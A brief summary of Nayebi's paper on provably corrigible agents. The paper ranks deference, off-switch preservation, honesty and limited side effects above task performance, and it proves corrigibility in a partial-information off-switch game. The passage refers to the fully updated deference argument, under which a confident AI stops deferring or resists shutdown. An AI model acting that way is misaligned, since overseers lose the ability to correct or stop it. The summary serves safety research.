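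In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks the AI's aims instead of relying on its uncertainty. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and limiting side effects. The task comes last, so no improvement in the task can justify a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. Within the game, this answers the fully updated deference argument, because the AI defers however confident it is about the task. The designers still have to define deference and the other aims, and the agent would put a faulty definition of deference ahead of everything else.
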